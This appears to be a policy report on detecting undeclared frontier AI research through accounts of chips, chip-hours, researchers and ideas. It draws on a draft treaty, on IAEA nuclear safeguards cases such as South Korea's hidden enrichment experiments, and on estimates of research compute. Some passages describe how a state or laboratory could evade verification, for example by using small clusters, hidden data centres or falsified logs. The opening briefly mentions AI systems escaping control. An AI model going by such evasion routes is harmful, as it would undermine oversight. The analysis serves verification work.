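# Detecting undisclosed frontier AI research by accounting for chips, people and resources

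## What counts as undeclared capability research

Frontier AI research aims to make the most capable artificial intelligence systems more capable. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, do most of it. Some researchers want states to limit this work, or at least to tell one another about it. They fear that systems far beyond human ability could escape control, or that a sudden lead by one power could alarm the other into acting rashly. As in arms control, a party to such an agreement could report most of its work and continue the rest in secret.

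One way to look for undeclared research is to keep accounts of what research uses and produces. It uses chips, electricity, money and skilled people's time, and it produces models, papers and ideas. A verifier (another state, an international body, a regulator or an appointed auditor) can compare those accounts with what the party reported and look for a gap.

Capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to reach the same ability with less computing power. A declared programme consists of the sites, chips, staff and projects that a party has reported to a verifier. Undeclared research is capability research that a party left out of its declaration even though a reporting duty or a limit covers it. A company that secretly builds a model in a country with no reporting duty is therefore not doing undeclared research in this sense.

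### Compute and its units

Nearly all current frontier systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training builds or changes a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights using data. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, without changing the weights. Both consist mostly of enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, which specialised AI chips perform. "Compute" means computing power, either as hardware owned or as calculations performed.

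The unit for calculations is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. The unit for hardware is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, set it at 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The two units connect in a simple way:

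FLOP performed = chips × rated speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Training DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to the draft treaty. At half their rated speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents could do that much computation in about 17 hours. A hundred would need nearly two years, and eight would need 24 years. Accounts of chip use are often given in chip-hours instead, where one chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour.

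### Research, development and deployment

Research, in the narrow sense, looks for better methods, such as a new way to train, a better mix of data, or a network design that learns more from each example. Development applies known methods in one large training run to build a particular model. Deployment puts the finished model to use through inference.

A limit on development alone would weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a cap on training would permit a model that would take 27 times the cap to train today. This is the argument for an agreement to cover research too, although Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea.

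In practice the three activities overlap. Researchers often have to repeat a promising small experiment at larger scale before they can trust it, and a large enough experiment is hard to tell from development. Deployment can also become research. In the follow-up *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), the draft treaty's first author, expects AI systems to take over a substantial share of research work. A data centre that only runs finished models may then be doing research. The hardware alone doesn't show which activity is under way because, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

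A hospital group that trains a model to read scans could advance general AI capabilities by accident. The draft treaty allows research on specific applications, including medical diagnosis, provided that it does not advance general abilities. Suppose the team finds a training method that reaches the same accuracy with a third of the compute, and the method is not specific to scans. It might reduce the compute needed to train a general language model just as much. The method would then be a capability advance despite its medical purpose, and the team may not know this until somebody tries it elsewhere. The draft would have each state set up a secure channel for reporting such accidental advances.

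For a second case, suppose a company doing ordinary commercial engineering finds that a model it already serves to customers solves harder problems when the model drafts many answers and picks the best. This involves no training and leaves the weights unchanged, but it is capability research under the definition above because its aim is a system that can do more. A company could in good faith read the draft treaty either way. The treaty's definition of frontier methods excludes techniques that do not alter a model's parameters, such as prompting, but its commentary on restricted research lists advances in inference algorithms among the progress to prevent.

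Scher does not say where the boundary lies and asks only how anyone could verify a restriction once states had set one. The draft treaty would have a standing office sort restricted research into a controlled class, allowed under monitoring, and a prohibited class. An office of this kind seems unavoidable, because without rulings in advance, a party caught with an unreported project can always claim, sometimes truthfully, that it read the rule differently.

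### Three evaders

Scher describes three kinds of actor who might break a restriction but does not say how many chips each would have. The chip counts given here are assumptions, chosen to differ widely between the three cases.

The state project is a secret government programme with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. It is highly competent at security and may have undeclared data centres. The verifier may not know it exists, so the task is to find it.

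The declared laboratory is a known developer that hides one line of work inside a legitimate business. Scher names OpenAI, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect as examples of the type, not as suspects, and describes such organisations as generally law-abiding. The verifier knows the address, the chips and most of the staff, but not whether all the work there matches the declaration.

The small group has 8 to 100 chips. Scher has in mind rogue academics and others with few resources, perhaps driven by ideology, who would make progress slowly or through a new approach to AI, if at all. Money is not much of an obstacle at this size. At the draft treaty's estimate of around $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025, eight would cost about $250,000 and a hundred about $3 million.

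### Which duties exist

In Europe and the United States, the binding rules apply mainly to models and their developers, and only marginally to research. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. A provider whose model passes a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP must also notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. Of the rules in force, this notification requirement is the closest to a declaration of frontier work. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the Act exempts systems built solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

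California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. It covers slightly more of a company's internal activity than the European rules do, because developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers safety plans and incident reports. Neither law requires developers to list their research projects.

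These rules depend heavily on what developers report about themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, reaches the same conclusion about oversight in the EU, the US and China, and adds that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. Of the three evaders, only the declared laboratory has much to report under such laws. A state project falls outside the European Act, and a small group would rarely come near the compute thresholds.

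Other commitments are voluntary. The White House accord of September 2026 between the US government and leading AI companies has no legal force. Laboratories also paused some of their own training during 2026, on terms they set themselves. Such a pause may be genuine, but an outsider who has seen neither the chip logs nor the list of running jobs cannot tell a full stop from a partial one and has to rely on the company's announcement.

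The United States and China have agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November 2026, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which match closely except that the Chinese one uses "AI" where the American one uses "super intelligence". Both provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for alerts about incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November summit in Shenzhen that he also expected the two sides to share practices for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

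The summit on 19 November added little that a verifier could use. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called for coordination against safety risks, while EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Donald Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain the technology. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* mentions pledges of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The most definite understanding was that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, which Bessent described in an interview cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That understanding concerns deployment, and none of these reports mentions a duty on either side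 to declare a chip, a training run or a research project.

Proposals go further. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the compute would check that notice before granting access. Daley examines a possible US–China deal that would prohibit large training runs unless the parties declare them in advance and accept monitoring. He considers such a deal plausible only while neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A state that did expect this would have a strong reason to stay out.

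### The MIRI draft treaty

The fullest proposal is the draft by Scher and colleagues, which specifies what a party would have to declare. That detail is useful even to the many readers who want some limit on AI but will not share the premise of the draft's preamble, which refers to the deaths of all people.

Under the treaty, the United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body under the council would keep the registers and set inspection methods. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require advance reports of those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors from both countries would have to be present for each reported run and approve it in writing, after checking that its code uses only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

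Any cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents would have to sit in a declared facility. Each party would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days of the treaty's start and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. Transfers would need 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until the technical body had certified their destruction. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to their installation, and inspectors at the declared sites would check what the chips were being used for.

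The research articles cover better training methods for general-purpose systems, ways to spread training across scattered sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. To check compliance, the two powers would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in selected organisations. The draft also protects whistleblowers and allows challenge inspections of suspected sites. But those inspections need the Council's consensus, and the Council would begin with two members, so each could apparently block an inspection of itself.

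The drafters call their numbers best guesses and say the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They also concede that it remains a significant challenge to give each side confidence that the other has no secret project on undeclared chips.

### The argument for detection

Much of the hope for verification rests on a chain of claims that different authors defend in part. Put together, it runs:

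1. Frontier capability research needs a great deal of compute.
2. Nobody can hide that much compute.
3. The research also needs experts, and there are few of them.
4. The experts' work leaves traces.

Therefore a verifier would find undeclared research.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues that large-scale AI development requires computing clusters and data centres, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier work, and notes that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, which often creates a paper trail.

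The compute half of the argument works only if the research needs as much compute as would be hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. If useful research needs only a few hundred chips, it can go unnoticed even if frontier training needs far more compute than anyone could hide.

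The point about experts holds while people do the research, but weakens as AI systems take it over. Traces of forbidden work help only if someone can distinguish them from traces of permitted work in time to act. Daley remarks that a regime provides information but not a warning if it detects a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied.

For a declared laboratory, the conclusion can be false even when all four premises are true, because the verifier can already see the laboratory's chips, its experts and their records but still has to work out which of them served the hidden project.

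## What an account can prove, as nuclear safeguards show

For more than fifty years, nuclear inspectors have worked on both versions of this problem, hidden sites and hidden uses of known sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, checks that states which have renounced nuclear weapons do not make them from their civilian uranium and plutonium. These checks, called safeguards, are based on bookkeeping. Each state reports how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors compare the reports with what they find.

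### The balance and its error

The basic calculation is the material balance. A plant's operator measures the stock, records everything that comes in or goes out, usually for a year, and then measures the stock again. Inspectors check these figures with measurements of their own. If nothing has gone missing and every measurement is perfect, the result is zero:

Unaccounted-for amount = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

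The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes separate items from bulk material. Inspectors can count and identify items such as fuel assemblies, so the balance should be exactly zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. The balance almost never comes to zero for bulk material, such as plutonium dissolved in acid or ground to powder, because some of it sticks to pipes and filters and every weighing and chemical analysis has an error. Inspectors then have to judge whether the gap is larger than error alone would explain.

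They also need to know which gaps matter. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need in concentrated form. Both figures allow for losses during manufacture.

Japan's Rokkasho plant is planned to extract about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel. The IAEA expects plants of this type to close their plutonium balance with a standard error of about 1%. For a year's output at Rokkasho, that is about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

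*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives the formula that the IAEA once used to calculate the smallest loss inspectors could expect to notice. The formula multiplies the standard error by 3.29 to meet two requirements, a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing and a 95% chance of an alarm when the loss is real. Each requirement accounts for 1.645 standard errors if the errors follow a bell curve. In the example, the alarm would go off at a gap of 132 kg, but a loss would have to reach 263 kg to set it off 95% of the time. A loss of 8 kg would set it off about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is missing.

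For Rokkasho itself, Lyman quotes a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology of 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. The IAEA seems to have dropped this measure soon afterwards. Some observers see the change as a tightening of standards, while Lyman suggests it may also have hidden embarrassingly poor results.

### Detecting a loss in time

A late discovery may be useless, so the IAEA also sets detection deadlines based on how quickly a state could turn the material into weapon parts. The agency estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, one to three months for plutonium still inside used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. According to Lyman, the goals are to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium, three months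 for used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

A yearly balance cannot meet a one-month goal. More frequent balances would reveal a loss sooner, and the measurement error in each would be smaller because less material passes through the plant between them. The example plant handles about 154 kg in a week, and a 1% error on that is 1.5 kg, so an abrupt loss of 8 kg would stand out. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week. Operators therefore try to estimate what is in the pipes while the plant keeps running, a method known as near-real-time accountancy.

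The British plant Thorp had such a system, which its operator and European inspectors described in 2001 as fully operational. In 2005 the operator found that a pipe feeding one of the measuring tanks had leaked a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The plant's accountants noticed before anyone in charge of safety did, which counts in favour of the accounting, but the leak had begun eight months earlier.

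Even a known gap may take years to explain. The amount of plutonium unaccounted for at a fuel plant in Tokai-mura, Japan, had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. The operator had found powder sticking inside the equipment. The IAEA wanted it to cut open the sealed boxes in which workers handled the material and measure the powder directly, but the operator refused until an American campaign group made the gap public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that less than 10 kg remained unexplained.

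Lyman concludes that the agency hesitates to treat an unresolved discrepancy as a violation. He also notes that the people who designed Rokkasho's safeguards attributed the safeguards' success to the full cooperation of the operator and the state. An inspector can hardly count on that cooperation where a violation is most likely.

### Correct books and complete books

A balance tests only what somebody has entered in the books. The IAEA therefore distinguishes between the correctness and the completeness of a declaration. *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013) quotes the agency as saying that correctness concerns "the non-diversion of nuclear material from declared activities" and completeness concerns "the absence of undeclared nuclear activities in the State".

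Suppose a state declares an opening stock of 100 kg, imports 20 kg and exports 30 kg. Inspectors then count 90 kg, so the gap between the expected and counted stock is zero. If the state also supplies an undeclared second plant with 50 kg from its own mine, the gap is still zero because none of that material enters the calculation.

Iraq had agreed to safeguards on all its nuclear material, and inspectors visited the sites it declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the world learned that it had a secret nuclear weapons programme. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections. The IAEA (2013) later acknowledged that for many years it had focused on the material and facilities that states declared, and that its failure to detect Iraq's programme exposed the weakness of that approach.

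Better scales and more frequent inventories at the declared sites would have made the declared accounts more accurate, but inspectors would still have learned nothing about the rest of the country. In the IAEA's view, the rules did not prevent it from looking further, because its agreement with such a state covers all nuclear material in peaceful use there, declared or not. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* defends this reading and calls the earlier, narrower belief about the agency's authority ill-founded, though it also reports recent challenges to that authority.

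The IAEA now looks for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the state. A secret state AI project would fall in the third category, as Iraq's programme did. A declared laboratory that hides a line of work resembles the second. The agency's example of the second is an operator who irradiates undeclared uranium in a safeguarded reactor, then removes it with the plutonium it contains, and may leave every declared item in place.

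### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform programme called 93+2 to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of its proposals fitted within existing agreements. For those that needed new legal powers, the agency adopted a model agreement in 1997, the Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to accept.

The Protocol extends reporting to things that a material balance doesn't cover. A state must report its uranium mines, for example, and its exports of specialised equipment and certain non-nuclear materials, such as very pure graphite for reactors. Inspectors also gain access to more places.

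A state must also describe the nuclear fuel-cycle research that it funds, authorises or controls, and say where it takes place, even if the research involves no nuclear material. The Protocol defines such research by listing processes: converting and enriching uranium, making fuel, building reactors, reprocessing used fuel and treating certain kinds of waste. The definition excludes theoretical and basic science, as well as medical and agricultural applications.

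An AI agreement could copy the form of this rule, but its list of processes would be harder to write. Enrichment is a specific industrial step, and most research on it is recognisable as enrichment research. A general training method, however, can come out of applied work, as in the hospital's case, and a list broad enough to include it would also cover much of ordinary computer science.

When a state has accepted the Protocol, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. The agency draws this conclusion if it has evaluated everything it knows and found no indication of diversion or undeclared work. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, reports that the agency reached this conclusion for 72 countries in one round in the early 2020s. The agency was still evaluating whether 60 others had undeclared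 material or activities, and for 45 countries without the Protocol it drew a conclusion only about declared material.

So even with plutonium, which they can weigh, inspectors have to judge many indications to be confident that nothing is hidden. Lyman adds that the agency's director of safeguards conceded that the Protocol's powers could not guarantee that inspectors would discover every undeclared activity.

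Baker is more encouraged by the record. He finds no known major failure by the strongest version of each kind of nuclear verification, including safeguards with the Additional Protocol, and reports that these systems detected the few serious violations known to have been attempted. Both findings cover only known cases, since a violation that nobody found would not appear in the record. Baker also reports that the weaker, earlier safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, though outsiders discovered the programmes, or the states gave them up, before any produced a weapon.

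### The South Korean experiments

South Korea's Additional Protocol entered into force in February 2004. In its first declaration under the Protocol, that August, the government admitted that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) had used lasers to enrich uranium in early 2000 without reporting it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). The government said it had learned of the enrichment only in June 2004.

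In these tiny experiments, the scientists produced 200 milligrams of enriched uranium from 3.5 kg of natural uranium. The product averaged about 10% uranium-235 and reached at most 77%. According to South Korea, about 14 people took part, and only the institute's president authorised the work. The lasers belonged to a wider project on separating the isotopes of materials such as thallium and ytterbium, which have no nuclear use of this kind. Some preparatory tests used depleted uranium that safeguards rules exempt from ordinary controls.

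Older work came to light in the same year. In 1981 KAERI had irradiated 2.5 kg of depleted uranium for 82 days in a research reactor in Seoul, and in 1982 scientists dissolved it to study how to separate the plutonium. According to South Korea, the irradiation produced 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity. An official inventory dated 31 May 1982 wrongly listed the fuel as still in the reactor core after the scientists had dissolved it, and in 1983 South Korea reported it as a discarded assembly that had never been irradiated.

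In the IAEA's account, no gap in a material balance exposed either experiment. In November 1997, 15 years after the plutonium work, inspectors found two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium in samples from the shielded chambers beside the reactor. The technique was fairly new, so they treated the result with caution. They questioned South Korea in December 1999, and it acknowledged nothing. Further samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and an explanation came in March 2004, more than six years after the particles were found.

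The laser work came to light sooner, but inspectors did not find it themselves. The IAEA asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. Once the Protocol was in force, South Korea allowed a visit but did not let inspectors take samples. It still said that its laser enrichment research used no nuclear material, which the declaration in August contradicted.

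Accounts of the motive differ. Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* reports that KAERI did not tell its own ministry until late June 2004, apparently because it thought such a small amount could stay hidden. Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pattern Seen in S. Korea* cites people familiar with the investigation who said researchers had tried to block inspections and cover up the evidence. In either account, the timing suggests that the Protocol had an effect. A state that must declare its research has to ask its institutes what they have been doing, and the official who signs the declaration takes on a risk that previously lay with the scientists.

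An enquiry based on published information led South Korea to also declare a chemical enrichment experiment from 1979 to 1981. Follow-up inspections revealed work on uranium metal that the August declaration had left out. The laboratories that had made about 154 kg of the metal no longer existed by then, and the IAEA could not confirm how much they had produced. The IAEA's governing board called the failure to report a matter of serious concern but noted that the quantities were not significant (IAEA, 2004).

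The case gives some hope of detecting small-scale research, but only after a long delay. Detection also depended on two specks of dust that had lain in a chamber for 15 years and still showed what had happened there. Computing has no obvious counterpart, since a finished training run leaves no such trace on a chip. It may leave files and logs, but these are much easier to lose.

### Chips

Baker argues that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips would pose no foreseeable difficulties beyond those states have already managed in nuclear arms control. That preparation includes developing ways to inspect hardware without exposing private data. His argument does not cover research on a few dozen chips.

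For accounting purposes, a chip is much more like a fuel assembly than like plutonium powder. It is a discrete object that can carry a serial number, whereas powder can get stuck in pipes. A register of chips should balance exactly, so even one missing chip needs an explanation.

Inspectors do not have to examine every item either. If a site declares N items and D of them are missing or fake, the IAEA estimates the number to check as:

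n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here β is the risk the inspector will accept of missing every bad item. For a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1. At a site with 100,000 chips, inspectors would then have to check 230 chips if 1,000 were gone, about 2,300 if 100 were gone and about 25,000 if only 8 were gone. These figures assume that each check is infallible. A large theft takes few checks to find, but a loss just big enough to supply a small group could force inspectors to check a quarter of the site. An electronic roll-call of every chip would avoid the need for sampling, provided that the verifier could trust the replies.

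But a chip balance doesn't show how the chips were used. Plutonium that has gone into a bomb is missing from the store, whereas a chip used for six months of forbidden research is still in its rack at the next inventory, with the right serial number. A declared laboratory could therefore carry out forbidden research and still have a perfect chip account.

The state project poses the same problem as Iraq. Chips in an undeclared data centre do not appear in any declared site's records, so only an account that starts where chips are made, as in the MIRI draft treaty, would show that they are missing.

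Chip accounting also has no equivalent of the 8 kg significant quantity for plutonium, which rests on physics and has stayed the same for decades. The number of chips that would matter shrinks as methods improve, so a threshold for chips would need regular revision. Deadlines are equally a problem, because a large cluster can finish a training run in less than a day, while the draft treaty's registers could be up to 90 days old.

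### Chip-hours

Since chips survive their use, a verifier who cares about use has to account for time. The balance would look like this:

Unaccounted-for chip-hours = chips installed × hours elapsed − chip-hours of recorded work − recorded idle time

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has 87.6 million chip-hours available in a year. If its records were uncertain by 1%, as at the plutonium plant, the uncertainty would be 876,000 chip-hours, or 100 chips running all year. At half their rated speed, those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would be within the records' margin of error but exceeds the draft treaty's limit for a training run.

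Computers can log their own activity to well within 1%, so measurement need not cause this error. It is harder to establish that the log has not been falsified and that it covers every chip all the time.

A missed entry is also much harder to correct for computation than for nuclear material. At Tokai-mura the disputed plutonium was still inside the equipment, so after years of argument the operator could open the boxes and measure it. Computation leaves a later inspector nothing to measure unless someone recorded it or a secondary trace, such as an electricity reading, survives. It therefore has to be recorded as it happens, with equipment that the verifier trusts. An agreement that introduces such equipment in its third year can't close the balance for the first two.

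An account that balances also doesn't prove what the hours were used for. A laboratory could truthfully record every hour as "product testing" even if it spent some of them on a new training method.

### Ideas

The formula does not work for ideas, because knowledge is not conserved and has no agreed unit. If a researcher takes a new training method from a laboratory to a secret project, the laboratory still has the method, so a removal does not reduce the stock. An addition need not come from anywhere else, because two teams can have the same idea independently. A trained model's weights are easier to measure, because they are a file of a certain size, but copying them also leaves the original in place.

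A verifier can therefore account for ideas only by collecting indicators, such as who works on what, which papers appear or stop appearing, and whether a laboratory's models improve faster than its declared research would explain. Each indicator may justify a question, as published information did in South Korea, but a verifier cannot add them up to calculate how much is missing.

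## How much computing power capability research needs

Whether a verifier could find undeclared research by looking for chips depends on how few chips are enough to do it.

### What published innovations used

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first attempt to measure how much computing power capability research needs. Peter Barnett works at MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty. He started with two models whose developers had described their training in detail, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He then listed 36 methods used to pretrain these models or their direct predecessors. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. He chose methods because developers had used them, regardless of how often other papers cited them.

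For each method, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total FLOP and the combined rated speed of the chips. The total FLOP included the training of every model in the paper, even the comparison runs in which researchers changed or removed a component. The Transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips of that period. Together, the eight chips had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

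Half of the 36 methods took no more than about 10²¹ FLOP, roughly the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett has hardware figures for only 23 methods, and 13 of those used less computing power than eight H100s provide. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

A method can need little total computation but a lot of hardware, or the reverse. Nine of the 36 used a negligible amount of computation. Most of these are faster ways to get a mathematically identical result, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. But some needed a lot of hardware for a short time. One method from 2021 for spreading training across many chips used the equivalent of about 480 H100s. Only 10 of the 23 methods stay below both eight H100s and 10²¹ FLOP. A small group could therefore repeat much of the work on network design, but could not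 properly test ways to coordinate thousands of chips, which a state project would need and a small group would not.

This research used more compute than Barnett's figures show. Papers describe the experiments that worked and leave out many that failed. His totals also omit the earlier research behind each method and most of the later trials at larger scale. They exclude the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and everything done after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. But researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to economise. Barnett therefore calls his totals a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, but not on the compute they needed.

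Newer methods took more computation. All eight from 2024 took more than 10²¹ FLOP, and seven took more than 6 × 10²². Barnett finds that, excluding methods with negligible computation, the FLOP per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware about 2.1-fold. If both trends continued, the median in 2028 would be 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Research may be getting harder to do on a small scale. But the papers with more hardware also tended to use more FLOP, so part of the growth may only reflect the hardware researchers had available.

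### Small experiments and large models

An experiment that uses little compute may be enough to invent a method but not to show how useful it is. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They compared methods by their compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C FLOP to reach some result and a new one needs C/f, the gain is f.

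The team trained small language models, with at most 29 million weights, and changed one component at a time. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Together, all the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would predict a 21.7-fold one. Improvements evidently overlap, so researchers also have to test them in combination.

The Transformer's advantage grew when the team compared designs at increasing sizes. At a modest level of performance, it was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. At a higher level, it was 29 times as efficient. Extrapolating the trend to the compute budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives a 3,360-fold total gain for all the methods together. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the Transformer and the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between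 a larger model and more training text.

These are long extrapolations from very small models. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the multipliers are sensitive to the slope of the fitted lines and that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. They did not test the effect of better training data, and their study includes no innovations after 2023.

According to Barnett's figures, eight H100s could repeat the original Transformer experiments in under four hours, but would need about a year for the Chinchilla experiments, which took 10²³ FLOP. So a group with only eight H100s could have invented the Transformer, the more valuable of the two changes. But it might have mistaken the Transformer for a minor improvement, because most of the benefit appears only in models far larger than the group could train. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might do worse than existing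 ones at small scale but better at large scale. A group with few chips would probably discard those methods.

People who build large models describe the same difficulty. Scher cites Jeff Dean and Transformer co-inventor Noam Shazeer, both at Google, as saying that many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He has an obvious interest in ending those bans, and he was speaking of the company's needs in general. Still, DeepSeek is among the most economical of the leading developers, so his complaint deserves some weight.

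### What laboratories spend on experiments

Developers' budgets suggest that research needs far more compute than the published papers report. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments and to training that did not directly shape a public product.

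*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had recently listed their shares. Both trail the leading laboratories and can learn from their work, but they still spent much more on experiments than on final runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. A state project that started from published or stolen methods would probably have to run many experiments of its own too.

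If a secret project followed OpenAI's pattern, a final training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would come with another 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP of experiments. The total, 10²⁷ FLOP, would occupy 100,000 H100s for more than nine months. This is good evidence that frontier research needs a lot of compute, at least for an evader that wants to match the leading laboratories.

But a budget shows only what a laboratory chose to spend. A company with money will run any experiment whose result seems worth the cost, and its accounts cannot show how much slower its research would have gone with a tenth of the chips. Experiments' share of spending also overstates their share of computation, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The 2024 split may already be out of date. According to Cunningham and colleagues,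 OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal use of coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

A shortage of chips would hold back a hidden project less if good researchers could make do with fewer experiments, for example by designing better ones, stopping hopeless ones early or learning more from small models. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If a researcher's time becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute can largely replace each other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers to a fixed stock of chips eventually achieves almost nothing.

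In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58, so researchers and compute looked like good substitutes. When they instead counted near-frontier experiments, meaning research compute divided by the compute for training that year's models, σ was −0.10. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers without running more experiments does not increase research progress.

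Prices explain the difference. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought much more of it per researcher, which looks as if they were substituting compute for researchers. But models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to base a treaty on. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, even though their second model depends on that number. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments, unless the press report counted much experimental training as "training".

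Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the case against a hard limit. Its author, Tom Davidson, considers what would happen if AI systems supplied unlimited research labour while the stock of chips stayed fixed. If compute and labour are complements and he gives them equal weight, the standard formula has a ceiling:

Maximum speed-up = 2^(σ/(1 − σ))

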